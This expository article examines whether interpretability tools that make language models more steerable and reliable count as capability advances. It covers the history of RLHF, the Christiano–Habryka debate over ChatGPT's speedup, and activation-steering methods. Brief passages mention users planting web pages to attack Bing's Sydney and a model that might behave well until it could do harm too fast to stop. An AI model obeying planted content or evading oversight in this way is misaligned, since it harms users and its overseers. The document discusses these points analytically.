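# Whether making AI models steerable and reliable through interpretability counts as advancing capabilities

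## What counts as a capability, and what interpretability lets developers change

Interpretability is the study of the internal workings of neural networks, the systems behind current AI models. Developers design a training process through which a network learns its abilities, which are stored in billions of numbers called weights. Nobody can tell what these numbers do just by looking at them, so interpretability researchers build tools to find out. Many do this for safety, since a developer who can see how a model arrives at its outputs has a better chance of catching dangerous behaviour. But the same tools can make a model more reliable and easier to correct, which also makes it a better product. This raises the question of whether the work advances safety, AI capabilities, or both.

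An interpretability tool could halve a chatbot's false statements without changing its exam scores, which leaves open whether the chatbot has become more capable or safer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 exam questions correctly and makes up answers to the other 30. With the tool, it gets the same 70 right, makes up only 15 answers, and says it does not know the answers to the other 15. An examiner who counts only correct answers would give it 70 both times, but a lawyer using it for research would see half as many errors.

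### Abilities, tendencies and how to draw them out

*Capability* here means what an AI model can do at its best, under the strongest known methods of drawing out its performance. Many people use the word more broadly, for anything that makes a model more useful. *Propensity* is what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it can do. For example, a cook who tends to oversalt the soup may be able to season it well. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast. *Elicitation* means bringing out performance that a model can already give, usually through better prompts, extra software tools and small amounts of further training. Similarly, a written recipe may get a dish from a cook that a vague request never produced.

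*Steerability* is how precisely someone can change behaviour in an intended direction. The cook is highly steerable if the restaurant's owner asks for less salt and gets it, with the rest of the dish unchanged. *Reliability* is how consistently the cook succeeds at a dish they are able to make, such as a soufflé that rises on nineteen nights out of twenty. *Usefulness* is what the restaurant gains from these qualities, and it depends partly on things outside the cook, such as whether guests trust the kitchen enough to come.

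Capabilities and propensities also behave differently when one measures them, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain. More capability always helps. The standard formula from psychological testing is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the test taker, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The curve only rises with ability. A propensity, on the other hand, can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit b₁ and one falling at an upper limit b₂:

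P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when θ lies between the limits. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the curve becomes the ordinary capability curve.

One of the four propensities Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested is ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. The chatbot that gives 15 made-up answers instead of 30 has moved down this scale. If it moved much further, it would start declining questions it could have answered correctly, and its exam score would drop. The researchers found that models with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently, in predictable ways. A developer can therefore change the results users see without changing the model's capabilities.

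### When a model can do something

Reliability is part of what people mean when they say that a model can do something, so it is hard to say that only the chatbot's propensity changed, and not its capability.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old debate about what it means to say that a person can do something. On their conditional account, a model can do X, roughly, if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". A model tries to do X, in their sense, when being directed at X is the best explanation of its output, which makes no claim about whether it has a mind. They propose a test for this: the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the input changes in other ways. Suppose a model outputs 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing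 23 with 24 should change the output, but writing "plus" for the plus sign should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails this test, even though its answer to 23 + 34 is correct.

A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions (such as the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each next word), it reliably succeeds across a range of suitable questions whenever it tries. An evaluator should therefore test the model under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and measure the success rate among the rest.

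Harding and Sharadin have a good reason to require reliability. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every next word at random. UNIFORM has some tiny chance of producing any answer that a language model can produce, but it would be silly to credit it with the model's abilities. Technical definitions also require reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it reaches a threshold for reliable success. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance that is clearly above a baseline and stays there when the wording of the question changes slightly.

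A gain in reliability can therefore be a gain in capability, if it raises the model's success rate past the threshold. Whether it does depends largely on how one describes the task. The chatbot's capability to answer exam questions has not changed, but its capability to write an article with twenty factual claims, all of them true, may have. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, about 12% of articles will contain no false claims. Halving the error rate raises that to about 36%. Whether the chatbot can now write such an article depends on where one puts the threshold, and Harding and Sharadin accept that this varies with the capability. For a harmful capability, a single success may be cause for concern.

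The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out commitments for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, classes unreliability as a propensity rather than a capability. Its list of capabilities includes offensive hacking and the automation of AI research. "Lack of performance reliability" and the tendency to "hallucinate", or make up information, appear in a separate list of propensities, along with discriminatory bias. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post for AI researchers, assigns reliability to alignment work, which it defines as making systems safe, reliable and aligned with human values. But its definition of capabilities work includes better performance on existing tasks,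 so a tool that makes a model more reliable at an existing task fits both definitions.

The disagreement is partly about what the word "capability" means, but it can matter a good deal in practice. A laboratory that had promised to avoid capabilities research could work freely on reliability under the EU's classification, but under Harding and Sharadin's it would have to consider whether that work broke its promise. It is sensible to measure reliability separately from best performance, rather than let the choice of definition decide whether the work is acceptable.

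Harding and Sharadin also distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (displaying it successfully), as does *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery does not lose the ability in a badly lit room. Similarly, a better prompt can improve a model's performance without changing its competence. Harding and Sharadin describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard precedent in this debate, in much the same way. They say that for most capabilities, RLHF changes how often a model tries but not how successful it is when it tries.

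They also have to decide what counts as part of the model. They identify a model with its architecture and weights, and treat prompts and output filters as background conditions. Further training therefore produces a new model, whose capabilities one can compare with those of the old one. A tool that runs alongside unchanged weights is harder to classify. If it is a background condition, the original model had the ability all along and the tool supplied the right circumstances. If the tool is always on, it makes more sense on their view to count it as part of the model, which results in a new model with a new ability. Users might see the same drop in false statements either way.

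### Reading a model and changing it

Interpretability tools work on *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. At each stage, a language model holds a long list of these numbers for every word or word fragment. Researchers search the lists for *features*, which are patterns that correspond to a concept such as "this text is in French". A feature is often a direction in the space of possible activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that inspecting a network's individual units, its neurons, one by one works badly because single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of feature.

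A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one concept from a model's activations. They collect labelled examples, such as true and false statements, record the activations x for each, and fit weights w and a constant c so that σ(w·x + c) gives the probability that the concept is present. This requires choosing the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns features without being told which concepts to look for. It learns to reconstruct each list of activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary, and its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Researchers then label each feature based on which inputs activate it, though the label may not be accurate.

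A *steering vector* is a direction v that developers add to a model's activations while it runs. If the original activations are a list of numbers h, the model continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Adding a direction for French should shift the output towards French.

Unlike a steering vector, a probe or sparse autoencoder reads a model without changing its outputs. The reading affects performance only if people act on it, for example by blocking an answer, correcting the training data or using it as a signal in further training. Sharkey and colleagues list both monitoring a model and modifying its mechanisms among the field's goals, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Probes detect correlations, which do not establish that a model uses the information a probe finds. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed models for the kind of capability a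 user's request calls for, but did not test whether the models use that information when they select tools. Testing that would require intervening on the activations.

Still, what researchers have read of models' internals suggests that models have knowledge and abilities their outputs don't show. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises earlier findings that internal signals can predict whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different methods of prompting, steering and further training expose different fractions of a model's latent behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which steering or prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training.

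A tool can reduce false statements without eliciting knowledge that the model already has, because a signal that a claim is false does not contain the true claim. Such a signal may let the chatbot withhold 15 made-up answers but not help it find the right ones, which would explain why its exam score stayed at 70.

### Three questions to ask of an improvement

"Advancing capabilities" can refer to several different effects, and it helps to ask about them one at a time:

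1. Did the model's best obtainable performance rise?
2. Did users get more out of the model?
3. Did the work speed up AI development as a whole, through adoption, investment or new ideas?

Testing whether steering improves a model's best performance requires a fair comparison, with the strongest available elicitation for both the steered and unsteered models. If a steered model beats an unsteered one that had a careless prompt, the result may show only that the prompt was careless. The EU's code requires something similar in tests for dangerous capabilities, where developers must at least match the elicitation that people bent on misuse could manage. Harding and Sharadin add that if a very small amount of further training is enough to produce a skill, that is indirect evidence that the model already had it. A new tool may still draw out more than every older method could. The weights are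 then unchanged, but developers can get more from them, so this should count as an improvement in best performance.

Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, an inexperienced programmer might manage to create malware with the help of a model that could not create it alone. Test scores can therefore understate what a model lets people do, but they can also overstate how reliable it is in use. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models often achieve impressive accuracy in training conditions and then fail unexpectedly in the real world. A tool that prevents some of those failures may be very valuable to a hospital even if it doesn't improve the model's test scores.

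A tool can speed up AI development without improving the current model's best performance. This matters to people who worry about dangerous AI because they mostly fear systems more powerful than today's, and faster development leaves less time to learn how to control such systems before someone builds them. If the tool makes a model dependable enough to sell to banks and hospitals, the revenue can pay for training a stronger successor, and competitors may spend more to keep up. Sharkey and colleagues expect understanding to build trust and so allow deployment in safety-critical settings, which they count as a benefit. They also list better training among the field's goals, and an insight that improves training could feed directly into the next model. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists product launches among the advantages of alignment work, and names competition and capital investment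 among the forces that drive capabilities research.

These are plausible mechanisms, not measured effects. The same post also gives a reason to think the effect is small: the incentives behind capabilities research are so strong that it would be hard to slow in any case. If developers would have found another route to a dependable product within a few months, the tool brought the next generation of models forward by a few months at most. Whether that speedup is acceptable depends on how much the tool helps control those models.

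## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: an alignment method that made language models usable

Safety researchers have already argued at length about a speedup of this kind, from RLHF. Several of them developed RLHF as a first step towards aligning much more powerful systems, and it became a standard part of training commercial chatbots. People who worry about AI risk still disagree about how much it sped up AI development.

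### How the method works

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text, so it tends to continue a user's text when the user wanted an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, for a short story in French about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, which could plausibly come next on a page of writing exercises but didn't give the user a story.

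To fix this, Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses that hired contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

The second step used comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst, which is quicker than writing new ones and yields a lot of data, since nine ranked responses contain 36 pairs. The researchers then trained another network, the reward model, to give each response a score r such that

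P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all pairs in which they preferred A.

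The last step is the reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person has to read these responses, so a limited number of human rankings can guide a great deal of training. For a response y to a prompt x, the algorithm tries to maximise

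r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the probability of the response under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the imitation-trained model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model, and β sets its size. If training makes a response ten times as likely as it used to be, the penalty is about 2.3β. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes, scoring well without being any good.

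### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to three sizes of GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They asked contractors to compare the models' outputs on prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training prompts. The contractors preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

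A better prompt closed part of the gap. When the researchers put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode by adding examples to the prompt, InstructGPT's share of wins fell from 85% to 71%. The prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. That was far from an exhaustive search, so nobody knows how much more of the gap better prompting could have closed.

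InstructGPT was also more reliable. In tasks such as summarising a given text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was more steerable too, towards both good and bad behaviour. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when told to produce toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3.

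However, the training lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing plausible endings (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call performance lost by aligning a model an "alignment tax". They worried that this loss would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. Increasing the drift penalty never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores, and it significantly reduced the reward. Continuing to train the model to predict ordinary text alongside the reinforcement learning worked better. With this change, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and recovered much of the loss elsewhere, but it still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

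Little here suggests that the model's best obtainable performance rose. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could already do tasks such as answering questions about code, but needed more careful prompting. It answered one of their example questions about half the time. Users got far more out of InstructGPT, and the reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. That is encouraging for alignment, but it also gives companies a good reason to invest in AI.

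### Christiano's defence

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it became a pressing question whether RLHF had sped up AI development as a whole. Christiano (2023) defended the work soon afterwards in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and was a main author on the InstructGPT study.

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge a system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it on those judgements. He expected this to run into serious trouble eventually, because people may be unable to tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they had no interest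 in these deeper problems. He hoped a working version would change this. It would also provide components for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge.

Christiano thought that RLHF had done little to speed up AI. In his view, it was not very important to revenue at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had cruder ways to fix the obvious problems. He also thought that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that others would have built it. He expected safety research in general to contribute only a small part of total progress in capabilities, since safety researchers were few, were not trying to speed anything up, and worked in a field where each extra person adds less than the last. He accepted that a particular case could overturn this expectation. This matters because his argument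 is about the average project, and a few projects may account for most of the effect.

Christiano also doubted that holding back would help, and compared it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. He thought holding back would also create an *overhang*, unused potential that developers can later exploit all at once. Without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. Lower spending now would also leave room for faster growth later, so he preferred a world where training a transformative AI system costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion. And since he expected most of the effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, he thought an early delay was worth less than it seemed.

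### Habryka's reply and the $10 billion estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, replied that this was a strange thing to believe just after the success of ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought RLHF had removed a barrier to commercial use, and said he had been warning about this for two years.

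Christiano answered that other differences mattered more. The underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation, and anyone could easily try it. The public had not noticed how good language models already were, and would have found out soon anyway. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Comparing two earlier OpenAI models partly tests this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from the first to the second. But text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, so the comparison tests the value of reinforcement learning, not of human feedback as a whole, and the models may have differed in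 other ways. The InstructGPT experiment is a cleaner test. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate written examples. Reinforcement learning clearly helped, though a preference rate measures how often people liked one output more, not how much more they liked it or would have paid for it.

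Habryka explained his $10 billion figure in the comments on Christiano's post when asked for his reasoning. He guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year and varied by about half from year to year. If successful products accounted for half of that variation, their effect was $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT needed to account for only 8% to 20% of this to have a $10 billion effect. Another commenter thought the totals were far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. A lower total would make a $10 billion effect harder to believe, but if the effect were real, it would be a larger share of all investment.

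Christiano had taken the claim to be about a narrower kind of investment, and accepted $10 billion as an increase of 2% to 5% in this broad total. He estimated that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks.

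Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so do three to five times as much to hasten it. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. This worried him even more than the lost weeks, because more competitors would make regulation harder. Christiano later added a footnote on the same page, guessing that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

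These figures measure different things. The 1 to 4 weeks and the 8 to 16 weeks are for ChatGPT, and RLHF is responsible for only part of either. Habryka put that part at half or more, so his estimate implies at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF. Christiano would give RLHF a much smaller share, since he thought imitation would have done nearly as well. All the numbers are informed guesses, but even the highest is under four months.

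### Would someone else have built it?

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano complained that under Habryka's way of assigning credit, the amounts credited to each cause of AI investment would add up to far more than the total invested. By the same reasoning, the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders and the invention of the transformer (the network design behind current language models) could each be credited with billions.

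Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects often do add up to more than the total. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, each can claim all of its impact. Christiano himself noticed a second problem with his complaint, which is that the variances of independent causes add up, rather than their sizes. If 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, many cancel out, and the typical total change is √100 × $10 billion = $100 billion. ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect without crowding out the other causes.

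The more practical question is who would have built RLHF instead. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, in Christiano's view, would obviously have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka did not find this convincing, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if others had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial use. A laboratory that had built RLHF without influence from the same people would be better evidence.

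Other researchers were independently trying to make models follow instructions, and had put together two public collections of tasks, FLAN and T0, for this purpose. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each collection. The resulting models were about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to them nearly 80% of the time. The alternatives were therefore clearly worse for OpenAI's customers in 2022. Someone would probably have closed this gap, but it is much harder to say when.

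A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if others would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering matters mainly because it gets things done sooner and in a different way. He is right, but this weakens "someone else would have done it" as a defence. If building RLHF a year earlier gave safety researchers a year's benefit, it also gave companies a more useful product a year earlier. Judging the work requires comparing these two effects, both of which are smaller if others would have built RLHF anyway.

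### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. It became known as Sydney and soon drew attention for hostile and erratic replies. In the thread under Christiano's post, Habryka treated Sydney as a natural experiment. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, using the next best methods. If so, Habryka argued, those methods had produced a chatbot that was not commercially viable, while RLHF had produced ChatGPT.

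The comparison has weaknesses. It rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model, and a reply in the thread argued that Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, for example, which older models trained without RLHF did not do. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find, a form of attack that ChatGPT did not face at the time. Habryka accepted that poor training data might be the explanation, but offered to bet that more imitation alone would not fix the problem.

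Sydney is better evidence for the narrower claim that two training methods can give similar results on ordinary questions but differ greatly in how often the model says something disastrous, especially when people try to provoke it. Another commenter suggested that making such responses rarer was the main advantage of RLHF, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well they can prevent bad outputs. Benchmarks of average accuracy would not measure most of that advantage.

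### What later evidence adds

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka wrote that he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing this figure. But the figure does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of a free and convenient chat window.

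More evidence comes from *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who sides with Habryka. It reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected RLHF to be too simple to work. After DeepMind's team used it to build a chatbot called Sparrow, Hassabis said that the raw networks had not been compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF. His testimony is useful because he had no need to defend RLHF as safety research, though he was comparing it with raw networks, not with the best that imitation could do.

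The retrospective also weakens the claim that others would have done the work independently. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, where he persuaded colleagues to take large language models seriously and led the work on Sparrow. Anthropic, the third leading laboratory, was founded largely by people who had left OpenAI. According to *What just happened?*, the people most likely to have built RLHF at these companies were also motivated by safety, and each could justify going ahead by pointing to the others.

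One of its arguments fails, however. The author cites the contractors' preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as evidence that RLHF is far better than imitation, and says the larger model was trained by imitation. But Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-3 in that comparison, without any fine-tuning. The 73% preference between models of equal size is the better measure, and it also favors RLHF, but much less dramatically.

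*What just happened?* objects that people used the overhang argument to justify speeding up whichever part of AI development they wanted to work on. Speeding up one part slows later progress only if something else, such as the supply of computer chips, then holds it back. Since 2023 companies have put enormous sums into chips and data centres, and some safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that better software alone could lead to very rapid progress. If it could, early investment and work on algorithms brought that rapid progress closer.

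The safety benefits also turned out smaller than planned. Christiano and his colleagues had meant RLHF as a first step towards better ways for people to oversee AI, but *What just happened?* concludes that the next step more or less never came. Instead, Anthropic replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from AI models, beginning with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles. Developers still train models on preferences, but human comparisons are now only one source of them. Developers also use reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a maths answer is correct. This can teach a model to solve harder problems, which advances capabilities more directly than InstructGPT did.

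RLHF probably removed an obstacle to selling language models, and safety researchers probably removed it earlier than others would have. It is less clear whether the reinforcement learning step was essential, or whether the speedup was more than a few months.

### Could interpretability repeat this history?

To have a similar effect, interpretability would have to remove an obstacle to commercial use well before a cheaper method did. RLHF could do this because GPT-3 had abilities that ordinary users found hard to reach. Current chatbots already follow instructions, so casual users have much less to gain. The opportunity is larger where customers cannot accept occasional failures. Sydney suggests that rare bad outputs can decide whether a product is viable, so an interpretability tool that prevented them could bring in a lot of money.

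Interpretability tools face stiffer competition than RLHF did. In 2022 the alternatives to RLHF included prompts that researchers had come up with in an hour. To affect the pace of AI development much, a new interpretability tool has to beat RLHF itself, along with everything developers have since learned about prompting and fine-tuning. Interpretability tools may also spread more slowly than RLHF, which needs only a model's outputs and people's opinions of them. A probe or steering vector depends on the activations of a particular model, so developers must build a new one for each model they train, though a published method for building them can still spread quickly.

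A lack of commercial interest in a tool doesn't mean the tool has little commercial value. As Habryka remembered it, Christiano once argued that if the lack of RLHF were holding back commercial use, more people interested in capabilities would already have been working on it. ChatGPT's commercial success is a good reason to distrust that argument.

Holding an idea back may still be worthwhile. *What just happened?* mentions a researcher known as Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before answering) more than a year before it became common. She apparently chose not to publicise it. Others found it anyway, so her restraint could not have prevented its use, but a year is longer than any of the estimates for ChatGPT. For interpretability, how long such a delay lasted would depend on how many people outside the safety community were looking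 for the same tool.

RLHF and interpretability also differ in how they help with safety. RLHF rewards responses that look good to human raters, so it cannot correct faults they overlook. Interpretability might reveal such faults, and a developer can use a probe solely to monitor for dangerous behaviour, without improving the product. The difference shrinks when developers train models on what their interpretability tools detect, as they do when they compute rewards from a model's activations.

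Christiano had expected methods such as debate to start working with fairly small language models, but later judged that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. The commercial benefits of RLHF therefore arrived years before the safety research it was supposed to make possible. An interpretability project that makes models more useful now, but safer only if some later method succeeds, runs the same risk. A monitor that catches dangerous behaviour in a model already in use avoids this risk because its safety benefit is immediate.

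## Activation steering: changing a model's behaviour while it runs

RLHF changes a model's weights, so it can be hard to tell whether the model learned something new or just became more likely to use what it had already learned. Activation steering uses steering vectors and leaves the weights unchanged. If a steered model solves problems it used to get wrong, most of what it needed was probably already in the weights. This makes steering a good test case for whether drawing out an existing ability counts as advancing capabilities.

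### Building a steering vector

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The developer first collects questions that each have a sycophantic answer and a candid one. Raj (2026) used 900 such questions in *How Far Can You Steer?*. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a multiple-choice version in which the two answers are the letters A and B. The developer runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer, and records the activations at the answer letter.

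The second step is to average the differences:

v = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻),

where N is the number of questions, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the sycophantic and the candid answer to question i. Any single pair also differs in ways that have nothing to do with sycophancy, but over hundreds of pairs most of these differences should cancel out.

Finally, when the model answers a new question, the developer replaces its activations h with h + αv. A positive α should make the answer more sycophantic, and a negative α should make it less so. For example, suppose the activations were two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for candid ones. Then v would be (2, 0), and α = −0.5 would change activations of (4, 5) to (3, 5). In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, h contains 4,096 numbers.

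A developer could also write this change into the model permanently. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*, a layer computes Wx + b from its input x, where W and b are parameters learned in training. Steering gives Wx + b + αv, which is what the layer would compute if αv were added to b. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, only the permanent version is clearly a new model, even though the two give identical outputs.

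### Where to steer, and how hard

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the developer has to choose which one to steer. Very early layers may not represent the concept yet, and very late ones leave little computation to act on the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steered at layer 40 because half the network still lay ahead. Raj instead tried every layer at strengths (α) of 1 and −1, then tested the nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the network in two Llama models and one from Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so developers have to search again for each model.

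The strength α is harder to get right, because too large a value damages the output. The later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, which fill only a small part of the space of possible activations. A small α keeps the activations near this region, but a large one moves them far outside it, and the later layers may then produce nonsense.

Xu and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing a pair of opposite responses, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. If the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

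preference = log(P₊ / P₋), and utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)).

Utility is high when the model is likely to write either of the two reviews. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each starts at 30%. If steering changes them to 50% and 10%, the preference for the positive review rises and utility stays the same. If stronger steering changes them to 9% and 1%, the preference is even stronger, but the model writes something else 90% of the time. That could be "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", which Xu and colleagues give as an example of low utility. In their experiments, preference rose steadily with α and then levelled off, while utility was highest near α = 0 and fell on both sides. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that beyond a certain strength, the effect on toxicity and emotional tone stopped growing while fluency and repetition got sharply worse.

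Raj measured how much steering a model can take before it loses other abilities. He steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, making 56 combinations, and looked for the strongest effect that kept losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense within a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 combinations had no usable setting, and only 9 of the other 24 held up on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 held up, but the chosen settings also lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used to select them. The exact size of this loss is uncertain because Raj used only 64 of these problems and only 14 of the 56 individual changes were clear drops.

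This is an alignment tax like the one Ouyang and colleagues found with RLHF, except that the developer can undo it at any time by removing the vector. The model's best obtainable performance is therefore no lower than before, though users of the steered version get worse answers to maths problems.

### Steering along curves

Some of the damage may come from steering in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven possible answers form a ring, with the days in order. A straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the inside of the ring, where the model's activations do not normally lie.

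Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages and moved the activations along it in 50 small steps. The model's answer shifted from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. With straight-line steering, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Across four tasks, about days, months, letters and ages, steering along the curve produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than straight-line steering did.

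This is a gain in steerability. The researchers measured how natural the outputs were, not whether the model could do anything new. Their method also needs labelled examples and a concept with a known shape, though *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) has since removed the need to label each prompt. It is less clear how much steering along curves helps with traits like honesty, which, unlike the days of the week, have no natural order. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested a curved method on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and found that the method beat straight-line steering in some cases.

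### Comparing steering with prompts and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a less sycophantic chatbot can also ask for one in the prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They tried to make two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, bring each concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave every answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an incoherent answer gets no credit for mentioning the bridge.

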